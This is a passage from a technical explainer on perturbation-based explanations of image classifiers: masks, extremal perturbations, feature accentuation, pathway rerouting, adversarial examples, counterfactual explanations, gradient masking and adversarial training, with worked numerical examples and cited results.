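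The path also affects how the total is divided among the inputs. For f = x₁x₂, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each input 0.5. Raising x₁ first gives x₁ nothing and x₂ the full 1, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is still zero. On a photograph, the straight line brings in outlines and fine texture at the same rate. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say much of the speckle in the attribution maps comes from noisy gradients caused by the fine detail, so their path introduces the large structures first. They report cleaner maps, but say that the argument for their path doesn't guarantee a more faithful attribution.

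### What smoothing costs

Smoothing makes maps more stable across training runs. Ye and Farnia compared the 500 most important pixels in the maps from their two separately trained networks, each a ResNet-50 trained on 500,000 ImageNet images. They measured overlap as the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. SmoothGrad, with 100 noisy copies and σ at 15% of the range of pixel values, raised the overlap from 6% for plain gradients to 12%. The same smoothing raised it from 9% to 16% for Integrated Gradients. Even with smoothing, most of the top 500 pixels in one network's map were not in the other's top 500.

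Smoothing lowers fidelity, which Ye and Farnia define as closeness to the unsmoothed map. They prove an upper bound, proportional to σ, on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and the measured distance grew with σ on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Fidelity in this sense does not measure how accurately a map describes the network. In the two-input example, the SmoothGrad map with σ = 0.3 is equally far from the gradient map at every budget, yet it is a better guide than the gradient at a budget of 1 and a worse one at 0.3.

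For photographs, the usual noise is much larger than the changes allowed in a search. With σ at 15% of the pixel range, a noisy copy typically lies at an L2 distance of 58 from the original, compared with 4.6 for the earlier change of 3/255 to every colour value. To approximate the output within a given distance, Torop and colleagues suggest setting σ to that distance divided by the square root of the number of inputs. For a distance of 4.6, this gives a σ of about 1.2% of the pixel range, nearly 13 times smaller than the usual setting.

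Lim, Lee and Kim, in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021), study a related trade-off for masks, which keep some pixels and remove others. They approximate the loss near the image by a quadratic function and derive a radius within which the masked image keeps its class. The guaranteed radius is proportional to

$$\frac{\tau - \ell(x,m)}{\|m\|_1}$$

where m is the mask, ℓ(x, m) is the loss on the masked image, and τ is the highest loss at which the class is still correct. A sparser mask has a smaller L1 norm, which increases the radius. But removing too much evidence raises the loss and shrinks the numerator, so robustness eventually costs accuracy. Lim and colleagues derive the cost instead from an upper limit on the loss that grows with ‖m‖₁, but that limit favours sparse masks as well.

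Lim and colleagues also tested existing attribution methods on photographs that an attack had altered. Their relevance score, from 0 to 1, is high if keeping only the pixels marked as important preserves the class and removing them destroys it. On an ordinary ResNet-50 under the weakest attack, the gradient scored 0.03, Integrated Gradients 0.07 and SmoothGrad 0.18. Under the strongest, SmoothGrad fell to 0.04, about the same as the other two. Their own method scored at least 0.94 throughout, but it finds its mask by optimising almost exactly what the score measures.

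## Why are unrestricted searches hard to read, and which constraints help?

An input change that raises a unit's output more can be a worse explanation of that output. Suppose the Pomeranian covers a tenth of its photograph. The derivative of the "pomeranian" logit is ±0.003 for each of the dog's 15,053 colour values and ±0.001 for each of the other 135,475. With a limit of 3/255 on each value, changing only the dog raises the logit by 0.53 in the linear approximation. Changing the whole photograph raises it by 2.13, four times as much, but three quarters of that gain comes from the background. This larger change looks like faint noise spread evenly over the picture, even though each of the dog's values has three times the effect of a background value. Under an L2 limit, the dog's values would move three times as far as the others, but the background would still supply half of the gain.

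Depth can make this worse because a network can amplify a small pattern exponentially from layer to layer, as Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. If each of 16 layers makes a pattern 1.5 times stronger, it ends up 657 times stronger. An optimiser will find such patterns even if they are unrelated to the objects in the photograph.

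A limit on pixel distance does little to stop the search from adding faint patterns. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) illustrates this with three images: one plain dark grey, one plain light grey, and one striped in the two shades. In L2 distance, the striped image is closer to each plain image than the plain images are to each other. But people notice the stripes immediately, and the early layers of a network respond to them strongly. Faint patterns therefore add little distance but can still have a large effect on the network.

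### Masks that delete parts of the image

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, argue that the meaning of an explanation depends on which input changes it considers. The gradient of a linear classifier, for example, is the same for every image, so it can't show what matters in a particular one. To find the important regions of a photograph, they consider only changes that delete something:

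$$\Phi(x;m) = m\odot x + (1-m)\odot r$$

The mask m has a value between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) for each pixel, and r is the replacement, such as a constant colour or random noise. They also use a version in which m sets how strongly each pixel is blurred. The "deletion game" looks for the smallest deletion that makes the class score f collapse:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\|1-m\|_1 + f(\Phi(x;m))$$

The "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high, by minimising λ‖m‖₁ − f(Φ(x;m)). The two games can select different regions. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping either one may preserve the "dog" score, but destroying the score requires deleting both.

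If the mask replaces deleted input with zeros, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask at the start of the search, before anything is deleted, is gradient times input. The search recomputes this derivative as it deletes more of the input, so it can account for regions that matter only together.

Masks can still exploit the network's quirks if each pixel has its own mask value, because the boundary between kept and removed pixels can form a pattern. In one photograph, Fong and Vedaldi's mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky and left the pole that it should have deleted. They therefore use a mask of only 28 by 28 values, which they enlarge and blur, and they shift the photograph slightly at random so that the mask can't rely on exact alignment. They also penalise differences between neighbouring mask values:

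$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u\|\nabla m(u)\|^{\beta} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f(\Phi(x_\tau;m))\right]$$

Here x_τ is the photograph shifted by τ pixels. The first term penalises deleting 100 pixels equally whether they form a square or are scattered. The second penalises the square less, because it has 40 edges between deleted and kept pixels, while 100 isolated pixels have 400. The search takes 300 steps with Adam, a common gradient-based optimiser.

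The masked photograph is itself an input, so anyone can test the explanation. For a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and found that blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar. The training images for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around it raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850.

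### Fixing the area of the mask

The answer still depends on the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the response, the size of the mask and its smoothness have no common unit, so the meaning of a given balance between them is unclear. For example, doubling all of a network's logits doesn't change which class wins, but if the target is a logit, it doubles the weight of the response relative to the mask's size. The preservation game may then keep more of the photograph.

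They remove this trade-off by fixing the fraction a of the image that the mask keeps:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\; f(m\otimes x) \quad \text{with} \quad \|m\|_1 = aN$$

Here N is the number of pixels, 𝓜 is a set of smooth masks, and m ⊗ x is the photograph with the pixels outside the mask blurred. The extremal perturbation is the mask of smallest area for which m ⊗ x reaches a chosen score, such as that of the original photograph.

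To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values from lowest to highest and compare them with the target r_a, a list of (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones:

$$R_a(m) = \|\text{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2$$

With five pixels and an area of 40%, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9) after sorting and has a loss of 0.15. A mask of 0.4 everywhere has nearly the same total, but its loss is 1.2. The loss therefore controls the area and pushes every pixel towards 0 or 1. The search subtracts λR_a from the score, where λ is so large that its exact value hardly affects the result.

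Smoothing needs some care too, because ordinary blurring weakens the mask. With blur weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), the mask (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), and no pixel is fully kept any more. Fong and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum:

$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar m(v)$$

With a kernel k of (0.5, 1, 0.5), the same mask becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Pixels with the value 1 keep it, and the mask can't change faster from one pixel to the next than the kernel does. In practice the method uses a softened maximum, which gives useful gradients to more pixels. The optimisation starts from a mask that keeps everything and takes 1,600 gradient steps for each area. It is usually run for six areas, from 5% to 80%.

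Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask can reach the chosen score, but this holds only for smooth masks, and only if the search has found the true maximum for each area. They also report that in 98.45% of photographs, larger masks never scored lower than smaller ones, up to the area where the score matches the original. A photograph that reaches its original score at 10% area would pass this test automatically, because only the 5% mask lies below that area and there is no other mask to compare it with.

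The same method works inside a network, where a mask can keep or remove whole channels. A channel is the grid of activations that comes from one learned detector. In one example, keeping 25 of the 528 channels in a layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet was enough to preserve the class score.

### Keeping hidden activations close

Elliott and colleagues allow any change to the pixels but charge for its effects inside the network. Their search looks for a nearby image x′ that gets a different label:

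$$\min_{x'}\; (M(x')-T)^2 + \lambda'\sum_l\|h_l(x')-h_l(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2$$

M is the original class's margin over the strongest other class, and h_l is the vector of activations in layer l. The target T is −2, so the search looks for an image on which another class leads by 2. For most tests, λ′ is 10,000 and λ is 1. The middle term, called a perceptual loss, keeps x′ in a "perceptual ball" of images that produce similar activations. Faint stripes in the background now incur a large penalty because they activate edge detectors in the early layers. To make a heatmap, Elliott and colleagues average each pixel's squared change over the three colours and usually blur the result.

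In their main test, they drew a box around the largest highlighted region in each of 2,000 photographs. They counted the box as an error if its overlap with the object's marked box was less than half of the two boxes' combined area. In three further tests, they also ran the search with and without the middle term. The deletion score is the classifier's average response as pixels are removed, most important first. The insertion score is its average response as pixels are added to a blurred copy in the same order. The pointing game checks whether the strongest point of the map lies on the object.

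| Test | Without the middle term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Deletion score, map not blurred (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Insertion score, map not blurred (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

Multiplying the map by the gradient lowered the localisation error further, to 0.41. The test used the first 2,000 ImageNet validation images, so the improvement from 0.46 to 0.43 amounts to about 60 images. Elliott and colleagues had also used the first 1,000 of these 2,000 images to choose which layers to constrain. The improvement in all four tests is more convincing than the size of the improvement in any one of them.

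Localisation also measures whether a map matches the object, but the network may have used something else. Elliott and colleagues list as failures maps that highlighted children near a tricycle and people in front of a mountain. These could be errors of the method, or the network could be using the children as evidence for a tricycle, just as it used the spoon as evidence for chocolate sauce.

### Making the change visible

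The changes found by Elliott and colleagues remain too small to see, so their maps show only where the network is sensitive. Feature accentuation makes larger changes that people can recognise, which also show what it responds to. It starts from a real photograph x and exaggerates whatever excites the chosen unit:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[f(\tau(x')) - \lambda\|h_\ell(\tau(x'))-h_\ell(\tau(x))\|\right]$$

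Each τ is a random crop with added noise, and the second term compares the same crop of both images. The optimiser adjusts the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that make up the image (its Fourier representation) rather than adjusting pixels directly. It gives extra weight to low frequencies, which discourages fine noise. Each step averages over 16 crops, and the experiments use 100 steps.

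The choice of layer ℓ strongly affects the result. If the penalty compares pixels, faint patterns spread over the whole image. If it compares activations in a late layer, strange new objects appear. An early layer works best because it lets the search strengthen details that are already there. The weight λ is also useful only within a narrow range. On one side of that range the image doesn't visibly change, and on the other it no longer resembles the original. The range differs between networks but is similar across photographs on the same network.

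*Feature Accentuation* uses the method to explain a network's mistakes. A network had labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and the altered photograph suggested that it had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the truck's side. In a picture of archery labelled "chainsaw", the orange-tipped arrows became the handle and the grey shafts became the blade.

However, an exaggerated feature may not have been in the original photograph. When the target is "school bus", the search can turn parts of an iguana into a bus, although the iguana strongly lowers that logit. Conversely, a photograph that is already close to a local maximum barely changes, even though the feature is everywhere in it. *Feature Accentuation* therefore shows each change only where a separate attribution map marks the original region as important. It scales this map against values from many photographs, because scaling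 each map by its own maximum would always make some region look important.

In one experiment, nearly 300 participants guessed which of two image patches strongly activated a given neuron. They chose correctly 58.4% of the time after seeing an accentuated image, 55.9% after seeing the image patch that most activated the neuron, and 50.3% with no explanation. The difference between the two explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.021), but people who saw accentuated images were still not far above chance. The task was deliberately hard, since the patches to be explained were unlike the ones that activated the neuron most.

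### High scores through a different route

All of these searches score a change partly by the unit's output, and a network can produce the same output in different ways. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how easily a mask can create false evidence. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for a mask that would produce a class that wasn't in the picture, with no limit on the mask's size. The search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks.

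They then allowed a neuron to be active on the masked image only as far as the original image activated it:

$$0 \le h_i(x') \le h_i(x)$$

If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the original input, the mask may lower it as far as 0 but may not raise it above 2. The rule for negative activations mirrors this one. Discarding gradients through any neuron outside these bounds enforces the rule without changing the network. With this defence, the success rate fell to between 0% and 0.2%.

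Zhang and McMillan (2025) study this problem in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* and call it "pathway rerouting". They optimise five nested masks, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the photograph, and average them into one map. Each mask raises the class logit while staying close to its target area. Without further constraints, these maps get the highest insertion scores in the study.

To see where the scores come from, Zhang and McMillan ran the network on the original photograph and removed channels near the end of the network one at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. The unconstrained maps kept 79% of their insertion score on the image classifier VGG16 and 82% on ResNet-50, while the other methods with reasonable insertion scores kept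 36% to 46%. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 had almost no effect on any method. The unconstrained maps were therefore raising the class score largely through channels that weren't needed for the original prediction.

Tests on a plain black image gave even clearer evidence. A mask can create a pattern on such an image because the pixels it keeps stay black and the pixels it removes take on the replacement colour. Depending on the network, the unconstrained search produced the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the classes tried.

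Their remedy, ClipGrad, also filters gradients. The strict version, Value Matching, blocks any update that would move an activation further from its value on the original photograph. If a neuron's activation was originally 2 and is now 3, the search may lower it towards 2 but not raise it to 4. A looser version, Inactivated Binary Matching, only stops the search from raising neurons that were off in the original. The table gives results for VGG16. A map counts as fragmented if the largest connected piece of its top 20% of pixels contains less than a quarter of those pixels.

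| Result | Unconstrained | Inactivated Binary Matching | Value Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score | 0.729 | 0.566 | 0.512 |
| Share of it left after removing the channels | 79% | 42% | 36% |
| Fragmented maps | 100 of 100 | 23 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Average share of pixels in the largest piece | 2.4% | 61.2% | 75.7% |

Fragmentation alone doesn't prove rerouting, since a correct map of a leopard's spots would also be fragmented. The channel test is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. A one-sided version of ClipGrad, which blocks only decreases, kept 42% of its insertion score in the channel test on VGG16 but still produced 95.2% of the requested classes from a black image. On a vision transformer, the corresponding test, which removes image patches instead of channels, didn't distinguish the unconstrained search from two established methods.

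The result also isn't evidence against every mask search. Extremal perturbations kept only 37% of their insertion score on VGG16 and 41% on ResNet-50, about as much as the other methods. Zhang and McMillan's unconstrained masks had a target area but no smoothness requirement, so fixing the area alone doesn't prevent rerouting. Smooth masks seem to avoid most rerouting without using hidden activations.

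### The assumptions behind a readable answer

Each constraint limits the search to changes that someone has judged legitimate. Requiring a smooth mask means assuming that important evidence comes in compact regions. Fong and Vedaldi's masks often missed very small objects for this reason, while Wagner and colleagues, who impose no smoothness, could pick out the thin lines of a fence.

Wagner and colleagues also give each colour channel of a pixel its own mask value, so their maps can show a reliance on colour that a single value per pixel would hide. Their maps for school buses kept mostly yellow, while their maps for minivans kept mostly edges. When they swapped the colour channels of the photographs, 8.3% of the correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans.

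Constraining hidden activations rests on the assumption that the network's normal behaviour is what needs explaining. If faint background noise really can change the classification, the constraints hide a real effect that an unrestricted search would correctly show. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts explain part of what a network does, but want to describe how it works under normal conditions. *Feature Accentuation* acknowledges a similar conflict, because exposing a misleading feature may require an image quite unlike the original, and the method's penalty discourages such images.

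As with occlusion, a masked photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that evidence is missing. Masking can also raise the score. In one of Fong and colleagues' examples, a porcupine scored higher with only 15% of the photograph left sharp than with all of it sharp.

The choice of replacement also changes the results. When Zhang and McMillan used a constant colour to generate and test their Value Matching maps, the average insertion score was 0.487. With a blurred copy of the photograph, it was 0.628, perhaps because a blurred dog still contains some evidence of a dog. They suggest that more realistic replacements might limit rerouting, but they haven't tested this.

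## Why do adversarial attacks and saliency maps use the same computation?

Smooth masks and penalties on hidden activations keep a search away from faint, noise-like changes. An attacker wants exactly those changes, because people won't notice them, and can find them by leaving the constraints out. When Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples, they looked for the smallest change r that gives an image a chosen wrong label l:

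$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \text{class}(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

This is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) and adjusted the weight c to find a small change r that still produced the label l. They used L-BFGS, a solver that estimates curvature from successive gradients. On the image classifier AlexNet, the changes were typically 0.0065 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two grey levels out of 255. The network labelled all the altered photographs in their figure "ostrich".

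The searches in earlier sections fix the size of the change and maximize the output. This search instead finds the smallest change that produces a given outcome. Suppose a rival class's logit is 1 below the current class's, and the difference between them (rival minus current) is linear in the input, with gradient (3, −4, 0). A change of L2 norm ε can raise that difference by up to 5ε, so the label flips at ε = 0.2. The smallest flipping change is (0.12, −0.16, 0), which points in the same direction as the gradient. The table shows where some attacks and saliency methods differ.

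| Method | What the search raises | Limit on the change | Solver | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by Szegedy and colleagues | Match to a wrong label | Smallest L2 length | L-BFGS | Feed the changed image to the network |
| Fast gradient sign method | Loss | L-infinity | One gradient | Feed the changed image to the network |
| Attack by Mądry and colleagues | Loss | L-infinity | Projected gradient ascent | Feed the changed image to the network |
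| Gradient map | Class logit | L2 | One gradient | Show the change as a heatmap |
| Map by Singla and colleagues | Loss | L2, with few changed values | Proximal gradient steps | Show the change as a heatmap |

The last method raises the same quantity as the two attacks above it, so an attacker could try feeding its changed image straight to the classifier.

### The gradient supplies the direction

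The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the one-step perturbation under an L-infinity limit, with the loss in place of the unit's output. Iterated attacks use projected gradient ascent on the same loss.

A single step gives the worst possible change for logistic regression, a classifier that applies a sigmoid to a single linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%.

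Random changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. The digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

### An attack that starts with a saliency map

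Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, built an attack that uses a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. It tries to change as few of them as possible. To push an image towards a target class t, it gives each pixel i the score

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}<0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}>0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j\ne t}\dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

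where F_j is the network's output for class j. A pixel scores highly if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the combined output of the other classes. The attack turns the highest-ranked pixels white, computes a new map, and repeats until the network reports the target class or too many pixels have changed.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so in practice the attack scores pairs of pixels. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes combined, while a second has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel scores zero alone, but their derivatives sum to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives the pair a score of 26.55.

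Pairs are useful here because the attack takes its derivatives from the logits. If it used probabilities, which add up to one, any rise for the target would come with an equal total fall across the other classes. The score would then be the square of the target's derivative, and would rank the pixels in the same order as a gradient map that leaves out negative derivatives. Papernot and colleagues chose the logits because the softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the maps less accurate.

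On handwritten digits, the attack reached the chosen class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. When the attack started from a completely black image and targeted each digit in turn, the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable. The procedure can therefore also show what a class output responds to, much as activation maximisation does.

### How far each input can move without changing the label

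The length of the smallest label-changing perturbation is a single number for the whole image. Within that distance, the label stays the same in every direction. Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, get a number for each input by replacing this ball with a box whose sides can have different lengths. Input i may fall by up to uᵢ and rise by up to vᵢ, and they look for the largest box in which the label never changes:

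$$\max_{u,v\ge 0}\;\sum_i (u_i+v_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \text{class}(x+r)=c \;\text{ for every } r \text{ in the box}$$

An input is important if it has little room to move.

Nobody can check every point in the box, so they use a linear approximation of each class's output. Let g_j be the current class's lead over class j, and let h_j be the gradient of class j's output minus that of the current class. The worst point for the current class is then a corner of the box, where every input has moved as far as it can in class j's favour. This turns the problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently:

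$$\max_{u,v}\;\sum_i (u_i+v_i) \quad \text{with} \quad 0\le u_i,v_i\le\delta, \quad \sum_i \max\left(h_{ji}v_i,\,-h_{ji}u_i\right)\le g_j \;\text{ for all } j\ne c$$

We know the signs of the derivatives in advance, so we can tell which of the two terms is larger for each input, and every condition is linear. The importance of input i is 2δ − uᵢ − vᵢ.

In an example with one rival class, the lead is 0.35, h = (3, −4, 0) and δ = 0.1. Only a rise in the first input or a fall in the second reduces the lead, so the condition is 3v₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 0.35. A unit of v₁ uses up less of the lead than a unit of u₂, so v₁ gets the full 0.1, which leaves 0.0125 for u₂. The importances are 0, 0.0875 and 0, so the first input has none even though its derivative is three quarters the size of the second's.

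With one rival class, the programme allows change first in the inputs with the smallest derivatives. The result is a gradient map of the difference between the two classes, with nearly every value set to 0 or δ. Additional rivals add conditions, which allow more values between 0 and δ.

Hara and colleagues tested the method on 200 animal photographs with VGG16. They gave all the pixels in each 8 by 8 patch the same limits within a colour channel, and penalised violations of the conditions instead of forbidding them, because similar classes can make the conditions too strict. Then they turned the lowest-scoring pixels grey and counted how many photographs changed label. Few did, even with half of the pixels grey. They compared their maps with those of seven other methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, but most of these scored each pixel separately. Greying out whole patches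 leaves a more natural picture than greying out scattered pixels, so the patches may account for some of the method's success.

The test doesn't show that the label stays the same throughout the box. With δ = 0.1, a corner of the box can lie at an L2 distance of 39 from the photograph, more than eight times the distance produced by changing every colour value by 3/255. A linear approximation at the original photograph may be badly wrong that far away. The method also needs a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes, so it takes much more computation than a gradient map.

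### Is the smallest label-changing perturbation an explanation?

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and explains that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have changed the decision. This is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They noticed that the DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, and called this "a counterfactual by a different name". By this definition, the smallest perturbation that changes an input's label is also an explanation.

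But these perturbations don't seem to explain much. In practice, the smallest edit that changes the label of a bird photograph is spread over the picture and too faint to see, whereas Elliott and colleagues say one might hope it would alter the bird.

Wachter and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial images don't explain a classifier's output. Attackers measure distance in a way that favours small changes to many inputs over larger changes to a few, and the resulting images fall outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a way the world could have been. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons. They note that changing a single pixel is often enough to change a label, and that this explains nothing even though people can see the change. Adversarial images also keep fooling classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can exist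 in the real world.

Browne and Swift think the difference lies in what the inputs mean. Applicants understand what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. A useful counterfactual for an image would therefore need to refer to hidden neurons with known meanings, such as "this picture would have been labelled 'car' instead of 'building' if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active." But many neurons don't seem to have a clear meaning.

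Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the definitions differ because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier never made mistakes, the closest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 would still be a counterfactual, but there would be no adversarial examples. Attacks are also possible when the inputs are meaningful. For example, an applicant might get a loan by falsely declaring two extra pets.

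This shows that the concepts are different, but the same image can still be both an adversarial example and a counterfactual. Under Freiesleben's definitions, the altered image of the bird is both if an invisible change makes the network label the bird a toaster and no smaller change alters the label.

The classifier for 3s and 7s is a useful test because we know exactly what it computes. The worst change within the L-infinity budget is the sign of each weight. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people can't readily see what the resulting pattern has to do with 3s and 7s, but it describes exactly how to mislead this classifier. So a change that people can't interpret can still describe a model accurately, even if it is of little use to someone who wanted an explanation.

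*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular counterfactual and attack methods are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

Researchers who work with images now tend to require that the changed image also look plausible. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), adversarial images often change the label and stay close to the original but don't look plausible. Elliott and colleagues' penalty on hidden activations is one remedy. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, instead build the attack through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to filter out unnatural fine detail. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying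 Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search over a compact representation of the image instead of its pixels.

These methods add a second model to the explanation. If they add a smile to a face, the classifier may respond to smiles, or the second model may be unable to produce the change that the classifier responds to most. A plausible change can also be larger than the smallest one that changes the label. The method in *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gradually transforms an image into another class, and in most of the clothing examples, the first image to change label still looked adversarial. More meaningful changes appeared later in the transition, when the image was no longer the closest one with a different label.

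### When the gradient misleads both

Attacks fail when the gradient gives them no useful direction, a problem known as gradient masking. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, tested this with defensive distillation, which retrains a classifier on softened probabilities in a way that later pushes its own probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients almost vanish. On handwritten digits, the success rate of attacks that used the probabilities fell from 100% to 0.1%. Attacks that used the logits of the same network still succeeded at least 98.7% of the time, so the network was about as easy to fool as before.

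*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that seven of the nine defences it examined relied on unhelpful gradients, and that attackers can get around such defences. A saliency map of a saturated probability has the same problem, but it's harder to notice because a map of tiny, unreliable derivatives can look normal once it is scaled to full brightness, whereas a failed attack leaves the label unchanged. A simple check is to take a small step along the gradient and see whether the output rises as predicted.

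A small input change can also alter a saliency map sharply where the gradient changes quickly. Take the earlier function f = ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) at (1, 0.49). Raising x₂ by 0.02 increases the output only from 1 to 1.03, but the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (1, 3), so x₂ goes from having no importance to being the most important input. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that, in a single-layer model, the curvature of the score controls how much the map can vary.

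An attacker can exploit such instability by searching for an input change that alters the heatmap but keeps the label fixed. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The paper's heatmap shows how closely the vector for each image patch matches the vector for a piece of text, so it isn't a gradient map. The attack takes steps in the direction of the gradient's sign, then keeps only the largest pixel changes. In one example, CLIP still reported a bench, but the heatmap moved from the bench to the background.

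On ImageNet photographs, the overlap between the top patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed the same. No class probability changed by more than 0.004. The heatmaps changed less on Flickr30k, another photograph collection, where the overlap was 0.73 to 0.87.

The attack changed the patch vectors, so the result doesn't mean that the heatmap showed them incorrectly. CLIP takes its class from a separate vector for the whole image, so the patch vectors can move towards a different text while the class stays the same. The heatmap is therefore a poor explanation of the class, even when it correctly shows how well each patch matches the text.

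## What does adversarial training do to gradients and saliency maps?

Heatmaps are easy to manipulate when the gradient changes quickly as the input moves. Adversarial training can slow that change by training the network on perturbed inputs instead of clean ones. It finds the perturbations with the search that an attacker would use:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\right]$$

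Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximisation is the budgeted search described earlier, applied to the loss instead of a unit's output. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs that the search finds.

Adversarial training runs the search for every training image each time the network sees it, so 49,000 images and 100 passes over the data require 4.9 million searches. If each search takes ten steps, a weight update needs eleven forward and backward passes, compared with two if a single gradient step replaces the search. Adversarial training therefore tests that replacement on a very large scale. The test is also harder than explaining a finished network, because the weights adapt to whatever perturbations the training uses.

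### One-step training can collapse within an epoch

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one-step perturbations of 8/255. At first, a single step raised the loss almost as much as a multi-step search, whose average loss was never more than 5% higher. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

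To see what had happened to the gradient, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

where every entry of η is random between −ε and ε. An alignment of 1 means that the gradient has the same direction throughout the budget, and 0 means that gradients at nearby points are typically perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the typical angle between two gradients went from about 18 degrees to 87. The one-step and multi-step perturbations stopped pointing the same way at the same time.

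Single-step adversarial training can cause this because it only lowers the loss at the end of the step. Suppose the loss along the step rises by 4t(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the step taken. The slope at the start is 4, so the linear approximation predicts that the full step will raise the loss by 4. The full step actually leaves the loss unchanged, but half a step raises it by 1, so the network is still vulnerable to smaller steps.

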